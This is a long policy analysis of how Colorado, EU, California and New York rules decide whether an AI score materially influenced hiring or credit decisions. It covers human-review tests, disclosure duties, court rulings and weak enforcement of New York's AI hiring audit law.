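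The condition is much weaker when several good people compete for one job. Suppose she interviews five applicants, all good enough to hire. She has to reject four, and since each has some flaw, her notes will be consistent with rejecting any of them. The AI score could have determined which one she hired, yet all four rejections would pass. An employer can therefore satisfy the lenient standard in close contests, where a score is most likely to change the outcome.

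### The rules Colorado adopted

The attorney general circulated an interim draft on October 6. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, welcomed its adoption of the lenient standard. The draft kept the presumption, but Crenshaw (2026) noted that employers could now rebut it with consistently applied cut-offs, so the lenders had won that point. At the public hearing on October 26, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general's office had said only that it would use discretion and focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

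The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, though they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, describes an example in the rules that closely resembles the warehouse case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it. The manager can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

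Whether the rejected warehouse manager gets a letter therefore depends largely on the recruiter's records. If she kept notes of the interview, the employer can probably treat the score as de minimis and send nothing. If she conducted the same interview but kept no notes, the employer will have trouble proving that it took place. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips as concluding that "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

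The adopted rules also consider whether the decision maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. This is useful because authority and expertise are of little help to a recruiter who has to get through 200 CVs in an hour. It also conflicts with the reason many employers bought the software, which was to spend less time on each applicant. Staney writes that Colorado now treats that speed as evidence.

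The duties are still due to begin on January 1, 2027, but no employer faces immediate enforcement. xAI sued over the 2024 act in April, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). A court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules, and Staney reports that the order was still in force on December 3.

### Agreement and causation

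The Chamber objected mainly to the part of the presumption that depended on the AI's output being consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained recruiter triggers the presumption even if she reaches the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons, and this happens more often when the software is more accurate. He also pointed out that the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, and agreement between the two doesn't show that it did.

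The statistics support him. Suppose a recruiter picks 10 of 100 applicants for interview without letting the AI scores affect her, and the software recommends 10 at random. On average, the software will have recommended rejecting 81 of the 90 people she rejects. This agreement is very weak evidence of influence, because the recruiter and the software each reject most applicants. If she had glanced at the scores first, the October presumption would have covered all 81 rejections.

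Defenders of the presumption can reply that it only determines who has to produce evidence. The 81 applicants can't prove that the score influenced the recruiter, while the employer can do a lot to show that it didn't, for instance by hiding the scores until she has recorded her choices. The legislature also expressly allowed the attorney general to use "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". Nobody can observe influence directly, so any indicator will be imperfect. If the presumption is wrong and the employer can't rebut it, the employer has to send a letter and perhaps provide a second review, but it isn't found to have discriminated.

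This reply justifies a presumption, but not one triggered by agreement. Disagreement is a better indicator, because a recruiter who hires someone the software recommended rejecting has probably not deferred to it. The adopted rules appear to have moved in this direction. As Staney describes them, the presumption arises as soon as the recruiter sees the score, and the employer can use a decision that went against the AI as evidence to rebut the presumption.

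If so, the Chamber removed the trigger it disliked but ended up with a broader presumption. Crenshaw had wanted the state to rely on the reviewer's authority, expertise and independent analysis from the start, with no presumption based on agreement. That would avoid treating coincidence as influence. But unless the employer still had to prove all three, it could decide privately that its recruiters were independent without having to check.

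Crenshaw also argued that the presumption discourages human review because careful review earns no credit. That seems wrong about the rules as adopted, since careful review is the main way to rebut the presumption. The more likely problem is that employers will manufacture evidence of review. A form that makes every recruiter tick "I independently reviewed the candidate's materials" takes almost no effort and would look much the same whether or not the recruiter had reviewed them.

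### The consumer groups' case

EPIC, CFA and Fairplay supported the statute's definition of "materially influence" and worried mainly about how deployers would apply it. In July, before the attorney general had proposed either standard, they asked him to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" would not exempt a decision. They submitted further comments in October, and according to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

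Businesses can answer that a recruiter who approves the software's choices without looking at anything else does not meet even the lenient standard. Such a recruiter has not independently reviewed substantial information, and the ranked-list example in the adopted rules makes this explicit.

That is a good answer in principle, but the deployer applies the test first, and usually nobody checks. If it concludes the AI's influence was de minimis, it doesn't send a letter, so the applicant never learns there was anything to dispute. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure requirements, and deployers generally get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the law in its first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. With so little enforcement, the presumption will mainly lead cautious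 employers to keep records.

The groups also wanted to change the definition of an adverse outcome, which triggers the longer disclosure. The statute covers refusals, terminations, and prices or terms that are materially worse than those similar people receive and likely to limit the person's access. The groups proposed defining an adverse outcome by what affected consumers perceive as adverse, so that deployers couldn't define the term in their own favour.

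A test based on customers' perceptions would be very hard to apply, because a bank can't know which of its customers were disappointed by a 7% interest rate. It would also miss some of the people who most need a disclosure, such as a borrower who is happy with 9% because she doesn't know that similar borrowers pay 6%. The statute's comparison with similar people is better for her, although she still depends on the bank to make it.

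Their strongest argument was that an overly vague disclosure can be as useless as none, because a person can't correct a mistake in her data without knowing what data the deployer used. Businesses can reply that naming every source is costly, especially when a vendor bought the data from someone else. Crenshaw proposed disclosing categories such as "public records" instead. An applicant would then know what kind of mistake to look for, but not which court or data broker to ask about it.

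### A short notice, then a longer one

The first of Colorado's two notices, given before the decision, can be very short. The deployer has to state that it uses or will use covered software in a decision affecting the person, and explain how to get more information. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the statute doesn't specify anything else this notice must contain.

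An employer must give the first notice before it can know whether the software will materially influence the decision, because that depends on later events, such as how the interview goes and whether the recruiter keeps notes. It is therefore sensible to post the notice for everyone, which costs very little. Job applicants will then see much the same sentence at most large employers and learn almost nothing about the particular job.

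EPIC, CFA and Fairplay wanted a much fuller notice at this stage, covering the personal information the system assesses, how it weighs different characteristics, its training data and how the deployer tests it. Some of this might help an applicant choose between two lenders, but she would have to read it before every application, including the ones that succeed. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that Colorado leaves the detail until after an adverse outcome, while California puts more of it in the first notice.

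The second notice, sent after an adverse outcome, is longer. The August draft required the deployer to state what it decided, what the software was for, what role the software and any human reviewers played, and the principal reasons for the outcome. The draft treated "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient reason and "internal standards" as an insufficient one. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the deployer had to disclose it and explain what data went into it, as in the draft's example of a tenant whose risk score of 82 out of 100 doubled her deposit. A deployer that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision would break the law.

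The draft gave an example of how to describe the AI's role, in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it used an automated score, "equally weighted" with the scores of the employees who interviewed her. This is much better than "we used AI", because she learns that people also scored her and that the software's score counted as much as theirs. But she doesn't learn whether she would have got the job without the software's score.

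Suppose four interviewers each gave her 70, the software gave her 40, and the pass mark was 65. If all five scores count equally, her average is 64 and she fails, though she would have passed without the software's score. If the software had given her 60, her average would have been 68 and she would have passed. The sentence about equal weighting would be true in both cases. It is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the software counts for one score in five or for half the total. The separate duty to disclose a score that was a principal reason would help if she had all five scores, because she could then work out whether the software's score changed the result. But the draft doesn't clearly require the employer to give her the interviewers' scores.

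The refused loan applicant may learn less than the job candidate. Federal credit law already requires the bank to send her a notice with its reasons. Under the August draft, a bank that sent that notice would only have to add instructions for requesting more information about the software and an explanation of her rights. It would not have to describe the AI's role. This seems to conflict with the statute, which excuses a bank from sending a separate Colorado notice only if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements.

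She has the right to correct wrong facts, such as her income, but not the bank's scores, predictions or opinions. If she thinks the software had the right facts and misjudged her, she has to ask for a human review. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the bank 10 days to confirm her request and 45 to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. These conditions resemble those the bank could have used to show that the AI hadn't materially influenced the original refusal.

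## Human involvement as the test in Europe and California

In Colorado, a recruiter's careful review is evidence that an AI score had little influence on her decision. Under European data protection law and California's privacy rules, the review is itself the test. In principle, if a person really made the decision, the company has no special duty to tell the applicant about the software, no matter how much its score influenced that person. This test is practical because a regulator can more easily find out what a reviewer read and how long she took than how much the score influenced her. The EU's AI Act covers many of the same decisions but mostly disregards what the reviewer did.

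### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the right covers decisions that have legal effects on people or affect them to a similar degree. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three situations in which a bank can still leave such a decision to software: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, the applicant has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. In the first two, the applicant can insist that a person step in and can contest the result.

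The disclosure duties are in Articles 13 to 15, but they depend on the same definition. A company that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so around the time it obtains their data, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Anyone can ask for the same information later. Because of the word "solely", if the bank puts a person into the process, it no longer needs a legal ground for automating the decision and no longer has to tell the applicant about the automation.

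Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk press "confirm" on every refusal. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

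### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A woman identified only as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent her bank a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the agency had worked out the score, it gave her a general outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further, so she went to court.

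SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about OQ, because the bank was ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting her application. The Court saw that this would leave a gap in the law. The bank usually doesn't know how the score works, and the agency, which does, could say it had made no decision, so OQ could have asked both and received no explanation.

The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Because software alone produces the score, a loan officer's later involvement doesn't take it outside Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke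 it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

After SCHUFA, a test that was supposed to be about human involvement again depends partly on how much a score influences the decision. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* asks what drawing strongly on a score means in practice, and the Court gave no figure. If a bank refuses 60% of applicants with low scores and 10% of those with high ones, the score probably matters a good deal, but 60% isn't "almost all", and a court could reasonably decide either way. Even a figure near 100% has the weakness that Crenshaw found in Colorado's presumption. People with low scores often have unpaid debts that any loan officer would notice, so the officer might have refused most of them without the score.

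It is also unclear how far the ruling covers a score that the bank calculates itself. The Court defined "decision" broadly enough to include such a score, but much of its reasoning was about the gap between agency and lender, which does not exist when the same bank runs the model and refuses the loan.

### What the company then has to explain

SCHUFA left open how much "meaningful information" a person should get. The CJEU (2025) answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little, so the remaining question was how much it should have told her.

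The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the result. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

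The firm might tell her that she would have passed if she had missed no payments in the past year. This is better than the "equally weighted" sentence in Colorado's draft rules, because she can check whether she missed one. But the comparison changes her data while the software still makes the decision, so she doesn't learn whether a person reading the same file would have given her the contract.

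A company can't refuse disclosure just by calling its method a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court instead examines the disputed material in private and decides how much the person may see.

Stricter explanation requirements give companies more reason to stay below the threshold for automated decisions. A bank whose decisions count as automated has to explain its model in terms a customer can use. The GDPR requires much less if the bank hires a reviewer to make the decisions instead.

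### Material influence in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, attaches its duties to types of AI system. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

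- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

The phrase is nearly the same as Colorado's but matters much less, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her finances, reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring is profiling, so a bank can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the score was a minor factor. A program that ranks loan applications by the chance of repayment could not be exempt, though one that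 puts them in order of date could be.

The developer decides whether the exemption applies, based on what it intends the system to do. Banks then don't have to decide this themselves, but a developer can't know how loan officers will use the system. In the earlier example of the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital, the developer could honestly have called the tool preparatory, even though the AI summary left out her letter and the officer read nothing else.

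High-risk systems trigger two disclosure duties. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell those people. Because the duty covers assistance, there is no exception for human review. Under Article 86, a person can also obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Counting the person's own view of the harm is part of what the consumer groups wanted in Colorado.

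The duty to notify and the duty to explain have different thresholds. Everyone the system helps to assess gets the notice, but a bank could resist giving the explanation by arguing that its officer refused the applicant because of their debts, not the score. The different thresholds suit the different purposes of disclosure fairly well.

### What changed in 2026

No bank has to give these AI Act notices yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, delaying some duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to its preamble, late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had added to the burden on companies. The delay covers Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's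 *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists the Article 26(11) notice among the duties with fixed new dates. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

The amendment also weakened a duty that is relevant to human review. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A separate part of the act still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

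Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed but may. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to resist at first. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first draft had apparently dropped the changes to the article's structure.

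A leaked June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) still described Article 22 as a right, but its preamble included one of the Commission's clarifications, that a bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament hasn't adopted one and that talks can't start until it does. A draft from two of the Parliament's committees would largely keep the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

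The June clarification would change when a bank may automate, but not the disclosure threshold. It could still lead to more disclosure, because some banks presumably keep a reviewer mainly to avoid the ban and would have less need for one if automating became easier. They could also decide to keep the reviewer so that they don't have to explain the model.

### California's three conditions

California's rule comes from the state's privacy agency and applies to significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Businesses have to comply from January 1, 2027. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of ADMT, which covers technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Substantially replacing it means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a decision to count as having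 human involvement, the person making it must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The agency's earlier draft, from November 2024, was much broader and closer to Colorado's test. It also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. Businesses complained that this definition could cover spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency then removed the "substantially facilitates" wording. Board member Alastair Mactaggart said that "nothing is written in stone" and that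 the board could revisit anything unworkable, as IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports.

A business that uses ADMT must explain beforehand what the technology is for and how it works. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, and tell them on request how it used the technology to decide about them. None of this applies if a human reviewer meets the three conditions, so having a reviewer benefits a business more in California than in Colorado.

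Banks will often not need the exception, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes most of what a bank collects from personal loan applicants. The three conditions matter more to employers and landlords, although the agency lists lending as a significant decision.

### One loan officer under three laws

Suppose a trained loan officer sees a credit score with every application. She has the authority to overrule it, and does so in 1 of 200 files.

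If the score comes from an outside agency, SCHUFA is the closest precedent under the GDPR. If 50 of the 200 applicants scored below the bank's cut-off and her one exception was to approve one of them, she refused 49 of the 50, or 98%, which looks very much like "almost all cases". The score then probably counts as the decision, and the agency has to explain it. Her training and authority don't change this, because they affect only what happens after the software has produced the score. If the bank runs its own model, the answer is more likely to depend on how she handled the other 199 files.

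Under the AI Act, the bank would have to notify all 200 applicants from December 2027 because the system profiles them to assess their credit. Her record would not change this, even if she had overruled half the scores.

In California, assuming the financial exemption doesn't apply, she has the authority and presumably the knowledge that two of the conditions require. The remaining condition requires her to analyse the score and the other relevant information. The rule sets no minimum rate of disagreement, so an officer who studies every file and agrees with the software 199 times is fully involved.

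| Law | She studies every file | She approves the score without reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, score from an outside agency | Probably covered | Covered |
| GDPR, bank's own score | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| AI Act notice, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| California, if no exemption applies | Not covered | Covered |

Human involvement in a credit decision is a poor guide to what applicants want to know. Many would want to know that a program had rated how honest they sounded on the telephone. If a bank officer properly considered the rating and gave it almost no weight, California's rule would not require the bank to mention it. The AI Act probably would, because the program evaluates the applicant's reliability as part of a credit assessment.

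### Telling a reviewer from a rubber stamp

The main objection to these tests is that a company can remove its duty to disclose by adding a person who contributes nothing to the decision. National Law Review describes the exception as a way for organisations to use the technology and still avoid "burdensome compliance activities". A bank could pay someone to approve 200 AI scores a day, call her the decision maker and not tell applicants that AI was involved.

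The reply is that such a reviewer doesn't meet the test. She fails California's second condition because she analyses nothing, and the European guidelines don't count token gestures as human involvement. If her bank buys its scores from an agency, the score itself may be the decision under SCHUFA, whatever she does. This reply is right about what the rules mean but, as in Colorado, the bank is the first to judge whether its own reviewer meets the test. OQ at least knew of an outside agency she could ask, whereas someone refused by a bank that used its own model may have no such clue that a model was involved.

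A reviewer can meet every condition of the test and still defer to the score, as people in experiments often do. Defenders of the test can answer that it at least guarantees that someone with the power to approve the application has considered it. That is valuable, but an applicant whose score rests on a debt that isn't hers would still need to know about the score to correct the mistake.

A regulator would need more than the 1 in 200 figure to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one, because a careful officer working with a very good model could produce the same figure as an officer who never reads the files. System logs would help. Reviewing 200 files at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, so an officer who cleared them in one day can't have spent that long on each. The logs could also show whether she opened the payslips and bank statements, or only the page with the score.

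The regulator should also find out how hard it is for the reviewer to overrule a score. If overruling it takes a two-page form and a manager's signature, while accepting it takes one click, she has little authority in practice. The same is true if managers usually reverse her exceptions, or if her bonus depends on the number of files she closes. Her notes are useful evidence when they mention facts the model didn't have, such as a new job that starts next month. Identical notes in 199 files suggest that she pasted them in.

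The most direct way for the bank to test her review would be to add 20 files to her queue with scores that plainly don't fit the applicants, and correct them before any letters went out. At her usual rate of overruling 1 score in 200, she would overrule an average of 0.1 of them. If she normally agrees with the software because its scores are good, she should catch most of the 20. If she catches none, she is approving scores without really reviewing them, even though she has been trained to do so.

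## What New York employers disclosed when they judged AI's role themselves

A regulator can test a reviewer with planted scores only if it knows which companies to test. New York employers have been deciding for themselves whether to disclose under two rules, and hardly any have done so under either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell job applicants about software that plays a large enough part in screening them. Since March 2025, New York State has also asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether technology contributed.

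### When Local Law 144 applies

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a person. It applies only if an employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for a job or a promotion. Before using such a tool, the employer must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. The employer can do this by posting a clear notice on its careers page.

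The council didn't define "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did so in a rule. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer:

- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
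- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The department's 2022 draft said "overrule or modify", but the final rule dropped "modify". Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant 8 out of 10, sees a poor AI score and lowers her rating to 6. She has used the score to modify her conclusion, but not to overrule it if a 6 is still good enough for an interview. Removing "modify" therefore took a common way of using these tools out of the law. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) read the final rule as letting employers skip the audit whenever their use falls outside the three situations.

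The rule covers early screening. In one of its examples, an employer that uses software only to sort CVs and schedule interviews still needs an audit.

### How the weighting test behaves

The weighting test compares the AI score with each of the other criteria separately, never with their total. This makes the result depend on how many other criteria there are:

| Weight of the AI score | Weights of the other criteria | Does the weighting test cover it? |
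|---|---|---|
| 34% | 33% and 33% | Yes |
| 30% | 35% and 35% | No |
| 50% | 50% | No |
| 10% | Eighteen criteria at 5% each | Yes |

The rule can exempt a score that makes up half the decision and cover one that makes up a tenth. An employer can also change whether the rule applies without changing how it hires. If education and experience count for 33% each and the score for 34%, the employer can merge the first two into a single "CV" criterion at 66%, and the score no longer has the largest weight. It could also try splitting the score into "skills" and "fit" at 17% each, although the department might object that these are really one output.

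Weight is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives experience and the interview 35% each and the AI score 30%. Two finalists both get 70 for experience. Ana gets 74 for her interview and Ben gets 70, but the software gives Ana 40 and Ben 80. Ben wins 73 to 62.4, though Ana would have won without the software. The weighting test doesn't cover this case. The rule on overruling might, but only if someone had first concluded from the other evidence that Ana should get the job. An employer that simply adds up all three scores never reaches that conclusion, so the rule wouldn't apply.

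Many recruiters don't assign weights to their hiring criteria, so whoever has to decide whether the AI's score counted more than the interview is guessing. The employer has a strong incentive to guess that it didn't.

### What the students could find

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices. Wright and colleagues had trained them to search as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

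An employer for which the students found nothing may still have been complying with the law, so the results don't establish that some 95% of employers were breaking it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an empty search. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may have sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations, and the researchers use the term "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no visible disclosures is complying.

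The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, two sent audits that the students had missed. The sample was also limited, since most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates.

Those letters also produced the best evidence of how employers judged whether the law applied to them. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said it did not. Some may well have been right, but an outsider would need to know what software each one used and how much weight it gave the output. The law doesn't require employers that consider themselves exempt to disclose either. One of the other three said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. The law changed what that employer did, but a student searching its website would find no sign of the change.

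Employers that stay silent also make the published audits less representative. Each audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. But if ten employers audit their tools, and the four with ratios below 0.8 decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the public sees only the six audits with better results. Wright and colleagues suspected something like this, because a published audit can help someone sue for discrimination. They put the city's maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

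More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total. That is still very few for a city of New York's size, though again nobody knows how many there should have been.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

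The city relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested how it handled them by calling 311, the city's hotline, with questions about hiring tools. 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few real complaints and told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The low number of complaints is very weak evidence that violations were rare, because so many of the test calls failed to get through and most applicants who never got a notice would not complain even if the hotline worked perfectly.

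The auditors also repeated a check that the department had made of 32 companies. The department had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned things like the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. (One company may account for several.)

All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, which is how the department found them, through work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the stricter check still covered only employers that had decided the law applied to them. The auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other employers, and criticised the department for not following such leads itself. They concluded that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely had, whereas Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power.

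The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations that don't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had found. Without that study or other ways of finding violations, the department is unlikely to learn much about employers that have disclosed nothing.

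This may be changing. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and the mayor has given it more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher and more technical investigations, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

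More investigators could catch employers that have misjudged whether the law applies to them, but they couldn't act against an employer that counts its AI score for 30% and two other criteria for 35% each, because that employer is obeying the law.

### More than 160 layoff notices

New York State has in effect run a second trial of self-assessment, with a much simpler question. Employers planning a mass layoff or plant closure must send the state a WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, at least 90 days ahead. In March 2025 the state's labor department added a checkbox to the form so that employers could give "technological innovation or automation" as a reason for the job cuts. Employers that tick it then select the technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

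National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and that none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of press coverage, gives the same total and reports that the labor department's count of companies citing AI or automation was zero at the end of January 2026.

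One explanation is that technology really played no part in the layoffs. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new tool, so job losses may come long after they buy it. That is plausible for AI but harder to believe for everything the checkbox covers, because "automation" also includes warehouse robots and self-service tills, which were replacing workers well before chatbots. If technology had contributed to 5% of the layoffs and every company had answered honestly, about eight of the 160 companies should have ticked the box, and the chance of none doing so would be less than 1 in 3,000. At 1%, that chance is about 20%, so the absence of any ticks is believable only if technology almost never contributed.

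Another possibility is that companies answered honestly but read the question narrowly. Suppose an insurer closes a call centre of 300 people because sales have fallen, and picks it over another office because a chatbot now handles half the calls. Most people would probably say automation contributed to the layoffs. But the insurer's lawyer can say the reason was falling sales, and the form as described doesn't specify how large a contribution has to be to count. Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*, written when the governor first proposed the question, pointed out that the proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information.

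The remaining explanation is that companies knew the answer was yes and didn't want to give it. One paper briefly mentions the risk to a company's reputation. An employer that leaves the box empty avoids both bad publicity and the second menu.

The zero alone doesn't show which of the last two explanations is right, and the two overlap, because a company that fears bad headlines will find the narrow reading more persuasive. A clearer question would help distinguish them. If the state asked whether software now does any of the work that the dismissed employees did, the insurer could no longer answer no in good faith. In January 2026 a state senator introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8928* (2026), which would require employers to disclose AI or automation "as a factor" in layoffs. The bill would give the duty a firmer legal basis, but "a factor" is about as vague as "a reason".

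Connecticut's question is broader. Its new AI law, Public Act 26-15, applies to layoffs large enough to require notice under the federal WARN Act. Since October 1, 2026, those employers have had to tell the state if the job cuts are "related to" their use of AI "or another technological change", according to the statutory text quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). The insurer would find it much harder to deny that its layoffs were *related* to the chatbot. But a yes could refer to almost any new technology, and the quoted text doesn't include New York's follow-up question about which one, so Connecticut may get more admissions but learn less about AI from each.

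### Letting the discloser decide

There is a decent case for self-assessment, because employers know how they use their software and no city could inspect every hiring process in advance. Wright and colleagues accept that regulators commonly let companies work out how a rule applies to them. Income tax also relies on self-assessment, but a tax office can check what people declare against wage figures from their employers. New York City has no comparable records to check when an employer discloses nothing.

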